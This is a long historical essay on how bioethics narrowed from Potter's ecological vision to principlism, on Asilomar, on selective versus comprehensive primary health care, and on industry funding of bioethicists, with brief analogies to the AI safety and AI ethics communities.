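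Government needed similar help. A 1968 proposal in Congress would have created a National Commission on Health Science and Society, which could have covered some of Potter's questions. Many doctors and researchers opposed it. In 1974 Congress set up a weaker body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. It dealt only with experiments on people, could recommend rules but not enforce them, and lasted four years. Jay Katz, a law professor, later called the refusal to create a permanent board a "subterfuge" that kept awkward decisions out of public view.

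The law told the commissioners to identify the ethical principles that should underlie research on people. Their Belmont Report, published in 1979, named three and drew a practical requirement from each:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Researchers obtain informed consent |
| Beneficence | Researchers weigh the risks against the benefits |
| Justice | Researchers choose their subjects fairly |

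A committee can check a proposed experiment against this list in an afternoon. It could not have used Potter's test, the survival of the total ecosystem, to decide whether to approve a drug trial with 40 patients. Also in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published a textbook that expanded the list to four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. This approach, which critics call "principlism", became the standard method in hospitals and research committees.

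Funders also discouraged broader questions. The Hastings Center had refused corporate money to stay independent, but Stevens shows that public money brought pressure too. In 1971 a federal health official warned the center that administrators would lose interest unless it helped resolve problems as well as analyse them. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, refused to renew a grant for work on genetic technologies. Its reasons included an "antitechnological" bias and the center's failure to produce guidelines for screening agencies.

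The center settled on writing guidelines for technologies that it assumed would go ahead. This resembles capture, because the NIH put in writing what it wanted and the center's work took that form. But the center's leaders also had their own reasons for avoiding activism. They thought it would divide their members and damage their reputation for neutrality.

Georgetown's approach also suited the period. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in *Ethics and Policymaking* (Issues in Science and Technology) that scandals over medical experiments had made individual consent a public cause, while vaccination campaigns had made infectious disease seem beatable. But the environment was also becoming a public cause, with the first Earth Day in 1970, so lack of interest in Potter's subject cannot be the whole explanation.

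Potter's programme was partly at fault. According to Whitehouse, a true follower had to make personal commitments on population control and resource use, which was a lot to ask of a new colleague. In *Does clinical ethics need a Land Ethic?*, Wardrope (2019) complains that when Potter did write about medicine, he was preoccupied with overpopulation. But nobody had shown that Potter was wrong about the danger. Hospitals and agencies chose the version of bioethics they could use, without testing the merits of Potter's.

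Potter resembles AI safety and Georgetown resembles AI ethics only in part, so Georgetown's success does not show that the people who study present harms will win again. AI safety has several large patrons, whereas Potter never had one. AI safety researchers also have specific products to examine and can give a developer a test result within days, which makes them closer to Georgetown than to Potter in this respect.

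Georgetown is also a poor match for AI ethics. The historian David Rothman argued that the Johns Hopkins case helped make philosophy, rather than social science, the leading discipline in the new field. Review boards therefore debated what to do for each baby and seldom asked why most of the babies in intensive care came from poor families. When several black groups sued to stop compulsory testing of schoolchildren for sickle-cell anaemia, the Hastings Center would not join them, although it had published guidelines on mass genetic screening. AI ethics researchers who see biased software as a symptom of an unequal society would have lost these arguments in the 1970s too.

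### Potter after his defeat

Potter kept trying to restore his own meaning of "bioethics". In *Global Bioethics* (1988) he distinguished "medical" from "ecological" bioethics, and warned that a field devoted to the short-term health of individuals would lead at best to "miserable survival". Ten years later he and Whitehouse proposed the term "deep bioethics". None of the new names displaced the Georgetown meaning.

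Anderson (2023), in *Toward Planetary Health Ethics?*, suggests that much of Potter's programme passed into environmental ethics, a separate field that grew after the UN's 1972 conference on the environment in Stockholm. Philosophers in that field wrote about conservation, animal rights and capitalism but rarely about hospitals or human health. Lee (2017), in *A Bridge Back to the Future*, writes that biomedical and environmental ethics had "become strangers". Potter's definition therefore became irrelevant within bioethics, though many of its aims survived in environmental law and philosophy.

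Potter's standing has been higher abroad. In 2005 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a declaration on bioethics that covers social conditions and the environment as well as medicine. *Collective health within the framework of global bioethics* attributes this breadth to pressure from Latin American governments, with support from most of Africa, South Asia and the Arab world. Many of these countries had more to gain from discussing clean water than organ transplants. An anniversary volume from the Brazilian publisher PUCPRESS (2021) argues that Potter was right to define bioethics as a science of survival.

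The covid-19 pandemic and climate change have since brought Potter new readers. Anderson sees the pandemic as an opening for "planetary health ethics", which would treat damage to ecosystems as a cause of human disease. The Bioethics Today editorial *We Can and Must Rebuild the Bridges of Interdisciplinary Bioethics* partly blames principlism and the rise of bioethics as a medical profession for cutting the field off from other traditions. So far this revival consists mostly of scholars urging other scholars to change. Wardrope found in 2019 that neither Leopold nor Potter had significantly influenced the ethics of patient care. As recently as December 2025, *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* described two strands of research, one on medicine and the other on science and technology more broadly.

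### How theologians lost human genetic engineering

Theologians were among the first outsiders to question what biologists were doing. Of the Kennedy Institute's first five ethicists, four were Roman Catholics and one was a Mennonite. A generation later, theologians had little influence on policy about altering human genes. The sociologist Evans, in *Playing God?* (2002), explains how they lost their influence.

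Evans distinguishes two kinds of debate, adapting an idea from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "thick" debate, people argue about which ends are worth pursuing and whether a proposed action is consistent with them. In a "thin" debate, they take the ends for granted and ask which means best achieve them. The distinction also applies to AI.

| Subject | A thick question | A thin question |
|---|---|---|
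| Human genetic engineering | Should people try to improve their species, and what would count as better? | Do the benefits of this gene therapy outweigh the risks to a consenting patient? |
| Hiring software | Should a machine judge people at all? | Does this program reject women more often than equally qualified men? |
| Highly capable AI | Should anyone build a system that surpasses humans? | Does this model stay below the danger threshold its developer has set? |

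To follow the debate over time, Evans gathered publications on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to 1995, split them into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications, and analysed who cited whom. Citations indicate which writers others felt they had to answer and who was allied with whom. If theologians published as much as before but only other theologians cited them, they had lost influence. Evans also studied documents and interviews from two commissions that wrote about the subject, one set up by the government and the other by the United Methodist Church.

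In his account, scientists at first hoped to improve the human species. The public regarded questions about ends as the business of theologians, and by the mid-1960s theologians were challenging the scientists' aim. Their warnings alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider limits on research. The scientists then said they only wanted to relieve suffering, an end that hardly anyone disputes, and campaigned for advisory commissions in place of laws.

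On Evans's account, these commissions changed what counted as a good argument. Officials needed rules they could apply to everybody, so they wanted ends the whole public supposedly shared and a method that gave definite answers. Principlism supplied both, and a new profession of bioethicists grew up to apply it. Many theologians dropped their religious vocabulary, but they still wanted to argue about what a human being is or what medicine is for. Evans's *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* quotes the theologian James Gustafson, who foresaw this change in the 1970s. Gustafson compared the question of when to turn off a particular patient's respirator with the question of whether to pay a carpenter's helper $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

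Evans's clearest example began in 1980, when Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders wrote to President Carter that genetic engineers might be tempted to "play God". The President's Commission on bioethics took up the complaint in the early 1980s and decided that it was about safety. Evans calls this "transmutation", meaning that the commissioners picked a minor part of a belief because it matched an accepted principle, then treated the two as the same. The commission gave no answer to any religious leader who thought that nobody should redesign human beings, however safely.

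Thin rules did have force, however, because a university that ignores the Belmont principles can lose its federal research money. Doctors had decided such matters almost entirely by themselves until the mid-1960s, but within ten years a national commission with a lay majority was setting the standards. Patients and research subjects gained protections that the thick debate of the 1960s had not given them.

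Reviewers admired Evans's research but disputed parts of his explanation. The bioethicist Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, doubted that commissions had introduced the thin style, because their language differed little from that of two older statements on medical research, the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. This objection weakens Evans's account of the style's origin more than his claim that the commissions gave it legal authority.

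Wolpe's objection to the way Evans sorted authors is more serious. Evans's definition of a bioethicist excluded anyone who argued about ends, including Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders of their field. The finding that bioethicists argue thinly means little if the definition excludes everyone who doesn't. The citation data could still show that theologians lost influence, but not that everyone in the new profession argued thinly.

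In *Playing God?*, a review with the same title as the book, Ritola objected that the phrase "playing God" has no workable meaning. It could cover any interference with nature, which people do every day, or only supernatural acts, which they never perform. The commissioners may have turned the complaint about playing God into one about safety because safety was the only part they could define.

Wolpe also suggested that a public commission in a liberal democracy should not settle ultimate ends, which citizens should debate in newspapers, in churches and among friends. Evans later moved closer to this view. He now divides bioethics into four jurisdictions: research on people, advice in hospitals, public policy, and "cultural bioethics", in which people try to persuade one another about which ends to pursue. He advises theologians to concentrate on the last, since the other three have little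 room for debate about ends. But he also points out that nobody has established whether the public shares the four principles. His 2012 book counts eleven federal bioethics commissions since 1974, according to a review in Commonweal. The early ones caused little controversy, while later ones, including President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, divided people along political lines.

Both AI communities do thin work, though some members of each want a thick debate. An auditor who measures bias in hiring software and an engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities both assume that people will keep using or building such systems. Timnit Gebru, from AI ethics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, from AI safety, question whether anyone should build the most ambitious ones. If Evans is right about what officials want, governments will find the auditor and the engineer easier to work with than Gebru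 or Yudkowsky.

### Asilomar and the questions it left out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium with added genes might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some with genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

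The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans, which left the hazards of laboratory work. The participants ranked experiments by their likely danger and matched each rank with physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued similar guidelines for all the scientists it funded, and it began to relax them a few years later, when no harm had appeared.

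The science policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky criticised this process in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). He argued that by defining the problem as technical, the scientists had made themselves the only people qualified to solve it and left the public little say over the purposes of the research. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright compared American and British policy and argued that commercial and scientific competition, as well as new evidence, had driven governments to loosen the controls. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the Asilomar meeting. Stevens thinks the scientists of 1975 wanted to calm the public, whereas some geneticists in the early 1960s had tried to start a public debate about their own discoveries.

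Berg defended the narrow agenda in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that the organisers chose it because they had little time and because human applications were still speculative, whereas a risk to public health might be immediate. The outcome gives him some support, since the participants argued until the last morning even with one subject. They would probably have produced no rules if they had also had to settle the ethics of redesigning humans. But a narrow agenda was not enough without enforcement. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the guidelines.

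Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the scientists could have trusted the public more. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, including Krimsky, to examine them. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended allowing the work with a few extra precautions. But its members, like the scientists at Asilomar, considered only health and safety, so their recommendation does not show how a public debate about human genetic engineering would have gone.

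Work on the excluded subjects went ahead anyway. While the biologists met in California, the Soviet Union was building up a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make weapons. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. When about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI in biology and engineered organisms meant for use outside the laboratory. They evidently thought, as critics had said for years, that the limits of 1975 no longer made sense. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha warned scientists against using Asilomar as a model for gene editing, because it let researchers decide which questions the public could ask.

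AI researchers tried the opposite approach at the same place in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and published 23 principles for AI. The principles address concerns of both communities, including privacy, shared prosperity and the control of highly capable systems, but they are not binding. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should work out rules with the public before company researchers come to dominate a field. Company researchers already dominate AI, and no public agency funds enough of the leading companies' research to set binding conditions on it, as the NIH did for the research it funded in 1976.

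## Public health: living conditions or single diseases

People in public health have disagreed since the 1830s over whether to improve poor people's living conditions or fight particular diseases, and they have not been able to settle the question by counting deaths.

In 1839 William Farr, who compiled England's new national death statistics, attributed 63 deaths to starvation. He added that hunger killed many more people indirectly, by making them ill. Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the commission in charge of poor relief, wanted him to record the diseases instead. Chadwick had helped design the Poor Law of 1834, which made relief harder to get, so deaths from hunger counted against his policy. Hamlin (1995) treats the quarrel as an example of a lasting tension between a narrow mission to control infections and a broad one to deal with the social and economic causes of bad health (*Could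 you starve to death in England in 1839?*).

Chadwick reversed Farr's order of causes. He thought filth made people sick and sickness made them poor, so drains would also reduce the cost of poor relief. His 1842 report on the living conditions of labourers prepared the way for the Public Health Act of 1848, and *Updating Edwin Chadwick's seminal work on geographical inequalities by occupation* credits the act with large improvements in health. Removing sewage reduced disease even though Chadwick wrongly blamed bad smells, but it did not help families who lacked food.

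### Health for all, or a few diseases first

A similar disagreement divided international health agencies in the late 1970s. Since the 1950s the World Health Organization (WHO) and American agencies had tried to eradicate malaria through separate, specialised campaigns. Health planners call such campaigns "vertical" because one chain of command, from headquarters to the village, deals with one disease. A "horizontal" programme builds general services for whatever makes local people ill. By the early 1970s the vertical approach had many critics, and China's "barefoot doctors", villagers with basic medical training, suggested an alternative.

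The historian Cueto (2004) describes how the alternative became official policy. In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had offered $2 million towards the conference on condition that it was held in Soviet territory. Halfdan Mahler, the Danish doctor who led WHO, asked the delegates whether they were ready to fight "the political and technical battles" that reform would require. They approved a declaration by acclamation and adopted the goal of health for all by 2000.

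The declaration called health a human right and existing health inequalities unacceptable. It defined "primary health care" broadly enough to include food supply, safe water, sanitation and health education, as well as vaccines, care for mothers and children, and essential drugs. Ministries of farming, housing and education were to help, and communities had both a right and a duty to take part in planning. The declaration was much vaguer about funding, though it suggested that disarmament could release some money.

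The following year the Rockefeller Foundation held a small meeting at its conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. The president of the World Bank and the head of the American aid agency USAID helped organise it. The participants discussed a paper by Julia Walsh of Harvard and Kenneth Warren of the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980), a reprint of their 1979 article, Walsh and Warren called the goal of Alma-Ata "above reproach" but unattainable, because it would cost too much and need too many trained staff. They proposed an interim strategy.

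In the first of their method's two steps, planners rank diseases by how many people they infect, kill and disable, how severe the disability is, and how easily they can be controlled. Lassa fever killed between 30% and 66% of patients in known outbreaks, but it ranked low because doctors had no vaccine and little treatment. Roundworm infected a billion people but killed very few. Malaria ranked high because it infected more than 300 million people a year, killed about a million children a year in Africa alone, and responded to cheap drugs and spraying. Diarrhoea, measles, whooping cough, schistosomiasis (a parasitic disease caught from fresh water) and tetanus in newborns were also in the top group.

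In the second step, planners compare how much each programme would cost per death prevented. Walsh and Warren did this for an imaginary rural area of Africa with 500,000 people.

| Programme | Cost per person | Cost per infant or child death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Selective care from mobile units | $0.25 a year | $200–250 |
| Basic care from village health workers | $2.00 a year (median) | $700 (median; range $144–20,000) |
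| Mosquito control | $2.00 a year | $600 (infants only) |
| Shared water taps and sanitation | $30–54 to build | $3,600–4,300 |

The selective package consisted of childhood vaccines, tetanus vaccine for pregnant women, encouragement of breastfeeding, a malaria drug for feverish children, and packets of salts and sugar to prevent fatal dehydration in children with diarrhoea. At $0.25 per person, it would cost $125,000 a year and prevent between 500 and 625 deaths. Water and sanitation would cost at least $1.2 million a year, including upkeep and a share of the construction, and would prevent about 340 deaths.

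The two rows of the table are hard to compare, because the first is a projection for a package nobody had yet run, while the second comes from real projects, including their failures. The project with the most careful accounts, at Narangwal in India, had prevented infant deaths for $144 each through general medical care, less than the projected cost of selective care. Walsh and Warren also counted only deaths. They acknowledged that a nearby tap saves women hours of carrying water, but gave those hours no value. At the death rates they assumed, about 3,400 infants would die each year in an area of this size, and the package would prevent fewer than half of those deaths.

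James Grant, an American economist and lawyer, took over UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, in January 1980 and turned the idea into a campaign. UNICEF promoted four measures under the acronym GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. Unlike Walsh and Warren's list, GOBI left out the malaria drug and included regular weighing of infants. It also omitted treatment for pneumonia, a major cause of death, because in many countries only doctors could legally give antibiotics.

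Kenneth Newell, who had helped develop primary health care at WHO, called the selective version a "counter-revolution" and said it had to be rejected. Relations between WHO and UNICEF, the two sponsors of the Alma-Ata conference, became bitter.

### The best case for each side

Grant's supporters could point to rising vaccination rates and falling infant mortality. In 1980 about 20% of the world's infants received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. By 1990 the figure was 75%, according to Lawn, Rohde and colleagues (2008) in *Alma-Ata 30 years on*. In Colombia, where teachers, priests and police officers joined the campaign, coverage rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990, and infant mortality fell. A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet* estimated that vaccination had saved 154 million lives since 1974 and accounted for about 40% of the worldwide fall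 in infant mortality.

Walsh later made a moral argument for selection in *Selectivity within primary health care*, which was that resources are few and somebody has to choose. A ministry that does not rank diseases still has to spend its budget on something, and often spends it on a hospital in the capital. Grant meant the four measures to be a beginning. He expected countries to add others as each succeeded, until they provided the full range of services promised at Alma-Ata.

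His opponents doubted that this would happen. Rifkin and Walt (1986), in *Why Health Improves*, argue that the two approaches are irreconcilable because they differ over who decides. In selective care, professionals choose the diseases and ask communities to accept the treatment. In comprehensive care, people gain control over the conditions that make them ill, which takes much longer. Debabar Banerji, one of the critics Rifkin and Walt discuss, objected that selective care helps people with a priority disease and leaves the rest to suffer. Critics also objected to rehydration salts, because a child saved from diarrhoea soon falls ill again if the family's water is still dirty.

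The best evidence for the broader approach came from *Good Health at Low Cost*, which the Rockefeller Foundation published in 1985. Two of its three editors were Walsh and Warren, the leading advocates of selection. The book studied four places that had achieved long life expectancy on low incomes: China, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala. All four had invested in schooling, food and accessible clinics, but their governments had done so for decades, and it's hard to say how another country could copy them with a five-year grant.

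The selective campaign's gains were also fragile. Worldwide vaccine coverage fell to 71% by 1999, which Lawn and colleagues blame on the loss of Grant's leadership, poorer use of data, weak public involvement and the neglect of the poorest families. Coverage recovered to 79% in 2006, after new funders arrived. Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico expanded from a few measures to comprehensive systems, as Grant had hoped, while in Nigeria even immunisation stayed low.

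Neither side properly tested its approach against the other's. Lawn and colleagues describe an "almost complete lack of evidence" from evaluations of the two approaches. Supporters of comprehensive care tended to report how many health workers they had trained, while supporters of selective care reported coverage and deaths. *Comprehensive versus selective primary health care* (2004) judges the selective model a failure because preventable diseases remained a major problem after years of investment. The diseases did persist, but the comprehensive model had received too little money to allow a comparison.

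### What single-disease programmes do to general health services

A vertical programme may harm a district's other patients if it hires away the best nurses, or help them if it repairs the clinic and trains more nurses. The largest test concerns PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV that began in 2003 and has since cost more than $100 billion. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in maternal and child health after 2004 in 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with changes in 67 that received little or none. Vaccination rose more in the PEPFAR countries, child and maternal deaths fell more, and no measure showed that the programme had crowded out other care.

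Part of the fall in deaths is a direct effect of treating HIV, which keeps mothers alive and prevents babies from being born with the virus. Vaccination is a better test of side effects, but the results are less certain. The method assumes that both groups of countries were on similar paths beforehand. When Gaumer and colleagues allowed for the different years in which countries joined, this assumption held for three of the four vaccination measures only in the countries with the most funding or the closest joint planning. Earlier studies had conflicting results, and one linked HIV funding to fewer childhood vaccinations in Africa.

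A plausible reason for the benefits is that clinicians whom PEPFAR paid to work on HIV spent 30% to 40% of their time on general care. *Positive spill-over effects of ART scale up on wider health systems development* also reports that several other services improved in Ethiopia and Malawi as HIV treatment expanded. Both countries had used HIV money to address a general shortage of health workers.

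The campaign to eradicate polio, which began in 1988, had a more mixed effect. For *The effects of polio eradication efforts on health systems* (2021), Rodriguez, Neel and colleagues interviewed officials and health workers in seven countries. The campaign had built laboratories, improved the tracking of outbreaks and reached families whom other services missed. It had also drawn attention away from routine care and distorted local pay. Rodriguez and colleagues trace much of the harm to the early 2000s, when polio work separated from the general immunisation programme at the global level.

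The separation between polio work and routine immunisation varied by country. *Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel* reports a survey of 467 people on the polio payroll, who spent an average of 46% of their time on polio and 22% on routine immunisation. The shares were 40% and 32% in Chad, but 74% and 16% in Afghanistan. *30 years of polio campaigns in Ethiopia, India and Nigeria* reports that some of the campaign's leaders preferred the separation because they saw work on routine immunisation or clean water as a distraction from eradication, although both reduce polio. In this case the better-funded side made the distraction claim, against people who wanted to strengthen the whole system.

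A single-disease programme can strengthen general services, but money alone does not ensure this. It seems to happen mainly when the programme's managers hire and train people for more than one disease.

### The "diagonal" compromise and the aid cuts

After 2000 many health planners stopped treating work on living conditions and campaigns against single diseases as alternatives. In 2006 Jaime Sepúlveda and colleagues called Mexico's approach "diagonal". Its government had used vaccination and rehydration campaigns to reach families, then added vitamins, clean water and other services through the same clinics and visits. Deaths before the age of five fell from 64 to 23 per 1,000 births in 25 years. The researchers could not prove that the health programmes caused the fall, and they also linked it to women's education, water and sanitation.

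Many countries did something similar on a smaller scale. Days set aside for polio vaccination became "child health days", when families could also get vitamin A, deworming tablets and sometimes family planning. This meets a strict definition of cooperation, because one programme used its staff and money to deliver another's services. Communities gained less from the compromise. Lawn and colleagues think public participation in setting priorities is the Alma-Ata principle that planners have most clearly lost.

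In October 2018 WHO and UNICEF, which had long since reconciled, returned to Kazakhstan for a conference marking forty years since the Declaration of Alma-Ata. The new Declaration of Astana reaffirmed the earlier one and described primary health care as the foundation of universal health coverage, meaning that everyone can get the services they need without financial hardship. Some campaigners thought this too narrow, because a person can have full access to a clinic and still live beside an open sewer. Neither declaration came with dedicated funds.

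Funding for vertical programmes then shrank. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID. Several European governments also made cuts. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that international health aid fell by 21% in 2025, to about $39 billion. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and the polio campaign planned for a budget cut of about 40% that year.

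The cuts exposed a weakness that critics of vertical programmes had described for decades. Where donors paid the nurses and ran the supply chain, governments had no payroll or warehouse ready to take over. The polio campaign had put off planning for a handover, partly because officials feared the planning would distract from eradication. Other patients, who had benefited from sharing staff with HIV programmes, could now lose care too, because clinicians who lost their HIV-funded salaries would also stop treating them.

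In September 2025 the American government published a new strategy that borrowed some of the critics' language. The government criticised parallel systems run by outside organisations and promised to transfer work to national governments, but the strategy still concentrated on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, polio and outbreaks. The polio campaign, short of money, planned to share more work with measles campaigns. Funding shortages may therefore bring some programmes together, though a merger forced by a budget cut can reduce the work both programmes do.

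### Should epidemiologists study poverty?

Epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed and why, had their own version of this dispute. By the 1990s most of them looked for "risk factors", such as diet or smoking, that made one individual more likely to fall ill than another. Their textbooks described a "web of causation" in which many causes were connected. In 1994 the American epidemiologist Nancy Krieger asked whether anyone had seen the spider. She argued that the image presented poverty and cholesterol as the same kind of cause, without explaining who or what had produced them, and so led researchers to focus on the causes closest to the patient.

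Neil Pearce, a New Zealand epidemiologist, argued in 1996 that epidemiology had gained better methods but lost interest in whole populations. A researcher could measure a smoker's risk precisely without asking why smoking was becoming concentrated among the poor. That same year, Mervyn and Ezra Susser proposed that epidemiologists should work at several levels at once, from molecules to societies, because each level is nested in the next.

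Kenneth Rothman, Hans-Olov Adami and Dimitrios Trichopoulos replied in *The Lancet* in 1998 with "Should the mission of epidemiology include the eradication of poverty?" They accepted that poverty damages health, but argued that epidemiologists have no special skill in abolishing it and can do great good by finding causes that people can remove. Someone who learns that a food or a drug causes cancer can avoid it without waiting for society to become more equal. They also thought that scientists should keep research separate from political campaigning.

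Part of the quarrel was about what to research. Krieger, Pearce and the Sussers mainly wanted colleagues to study how social conditions cause disease, which is a smaller task than ending poverty. The rest of the quarrel was about which causes were more useful to study. An immediate cause of disease is easier to isolate and often easier to remove. But if poverty harms people in many ways, blocking one may leave the health gap between rich and poor much as it was. Bruce Link and Jo Phelan had made this argument in 1995, observing that richer people are usually the first to benefit from any new way of avoiding disease.

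Social epidemiology, the study of how social conditions affect health, grew quickly over the next decade. It owed much to a study of some 18,000 male civil servants in London, reported by Michael Marmot and colleagues since the 1970s. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. None of the men was destitute, and smoking and other familiar risks accounted for only part of the difference. Marmot could therefore answer sceptics with the same kind of data they used.

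Lisa Berkman and Ichiro Kawachi published the textbook *Social Epidemiology* in 2000, and from 2003 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, paid for young researchers in the subject at six universities. Rothman's own textbook, *Modern Epidemiology*, included a chapter on social epidemiology in its third edition, which he published with two colleagues in 2008. Social epidemiologists had joined the field without displacing researchers who studied risk factors, and both kinds of work have continued.

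Their influence on governments was weaker. In 2005 WHO set up a Commission on Social Determinants of Health, chaired by Marmot. In its 2008 report, the commission wrote that "social injustice is killing people on a grand scale" and set targets for narrowing the gaps in life expectancy and in child and maternal deaths. In 2025 WHO reported that the world would probably miss the targets. The commission had given the social definition official standing, but it had no budget to reward governments that followed its advice.

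### Measurability, cost or politics

Measurability explains much of what happened after 1978. Donors could count vaccinations within a year, but nobody could say when a village should have gained control over its own health. Within GOBI, agencies likewise concentrated on immunisation and rehydration, whose results they could track, and gave less to growth monitoring, which depended on faulty scales and on charts that many mothers could not read. Marmot's success also fits this pattern, since poverty became a respectable subject in epidemiology once researchers could measure death rates by rank.

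But Farr had also counted deaths. Officials can disregard figures that make their policy look bad, and Chadwick had more power than Farr. Breastfeeding may have fared badly within GOBI for a similar reason, since promoting it meant confronting an infant formula industry with sales of about $2 billion a year. The cuts of 2025 are an even clearer exception. PEPFAR's officials credit it with saving 25 million lives, and few aid programmes have better records, but this did not protect it from the freeze.

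Low cost explains less of selective care's success. It helped during the debt crises of the 1980s, when lenders pressed poor countries to cut public spending. Yet donors later spent more than $100 billion on HIV and about $20 billion on polio, so they were willing to spend heavily on single diseases. Sewers were also expensive. Supporters of Alma-Ata could not say what their plan would cost, which may have harmed them more than a high price would have.

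Many accounts explain the shift to selective care mainly by politics. Cueto (2015), in *The WHO and Primary Health Care during the 1980s*, stresses the rise of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who distrusted state planning and, in Reagan's case, the UN. The Bellagio meeting took place in April 1979, a month before Thatcher took office and almost two years before Reagan did, so conservative governments helped selective care spread but did not start it. Some of the resistance to primary health care also came from outside the political right. Many Latin American doctors did not want to share their work with village health workers, and some left-wing scholars dismissed primary health care as "primitive" care for the poor.

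The most likely explanation combines two of these causes, politics and measurability. Patrons considered only politically acceptable definitions of the problem, and among those they funded the ones with measurable results. Politics also affected how long the funding lasted. Comprehensive care was at a disadvantage on both counts, because it required governments to redistribute power and could not produce results by the next budget. Governments still endorsed it again in 2018, and the people running vertical programmes adopted parts of it when they found that delivering vaccines required working clinics.

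## When companies or governments take up one side

In the 1980s, the donors who preferred vaccination to village councils mostly funded people who already believed in vaccination. This was support rather than capture, which would mean that the donors had changed those people's work or conclusions. Support is easy to confuse with capture because funders look for people who agree with them.

### What would show capture

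To find out whether a company has influenced research, an investigator can compare the researchers it funded with those it didn't, check what the funded researchers published before the first payment, and look for documents such as a contract that lets the company withhold results. A government can appoint people who already hold the opinion it wants, so an investigator can look for appointments and dismissals that match how committee members voted.

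A study's funding source proves little by itself. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024) discusses a survey of trials in three leading medical journals. Industry-funded trials were more likely to be blinded and to have results on a public registry, both signs of good practice. They also had smaller samples, more often used a placebo as the comparison, and had more positive results. A company can therefore get a favorable result by choosing an easy comparison, even if everyone involved is honest.

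How much of a community has changed also matters. A company may completely control its own advisory board while the rest of the field carries on as before.

### Bioethicists on the payroll

By 2000, drug and biotechnology companies were paying many of the bioethicists who judged their work. Even the Hastings Center, which had once refused corporate money, was accepting it. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, became the best-known critic of these payments. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), he reported that SmithKline Beecham had given Stanford University $1 million for a programme on genetics. Pfizer, Monsanto and seven other companies supported the bioethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, whose director, Arthur Caplan, advised doctors to refuse the industry's gifts. The consumer group CSPI checked the websites of 89 bioethics organisations and found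 a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest only on the site of Caplan's centre.

In 2000 the *Hastings Center Report* published a special issue on the antidepressant Prozac, which Elliott helped put together. In one article the psychiatrist David Healy argued that manufacturers were selling psychiatric illnesses to sell drugs. Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, then ended its yearly gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, the center's largest corporate donation. The company said it considered information in the articles "biased and scientifically unfounded" (quoted in Healy, 2012).

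Lilly's letter is direct evidence of punishment, but not of capture. The editors had published the issue regardless of how Lilly might react. Capture would mean that they then avoided the subject while journals without drug money kept discussing it. Elliott worried that, in the long run, editors who often have to choose between scholarship and a funder will choose the funder.

Coyne, in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005), objected that Healy had interests of his own, since he had testified against Lilly in court and had links to Pharmacia, which was trying to sell a rival antidepressant. The journal had not told its readers about either. Its editor wrote to Coyne that the case had prompted the journal's first official policy on conflicts of interest. A psychiatric centre in Toronto, which had received $1.5 million from Lilly, withdrew a job offer to Healy after he gave a lecture that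 linked Prozac to suicide. Coyne also disputed the common inference that Lilly's money had influenced this decision. Elliott thought nobody could know whether it had, and Healy later announced, as part of a legal settlement, that drug companies had played no role.

Companies also set up their own ethics boards. Brian (2012) studied three of them in *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, interviewing executives, scientists and board members. SmithKline Beecham's board met in private, made no recommendations and did not steer research. It ended after the merger that created GlaxoSmithKline.

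The board at Advanced Cell Technology, a small firm that wanted to make stem cells from cloned human embryos, had more influence at first. Its members accepted $200 a day or no pay. Michael West, the chief executive, told Brian that the company delayed its research for 18 months while the board designed a consent process for women donating eggs. If he is right, the board slowed the company's work considerably, which is evidence against capture. But West's lawyers had told him that the board could not have a veto, and later managers became less cooperative. One member said that the board usually heard about a project only when it was "a fait accompli".

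All the members had accepted embryo research in principle before they joined. One member compared this to keeping opponents of organ transplants off a transplant committee. Because members were selected this way, West did not need to change anyone's opinion on the most disputed question.

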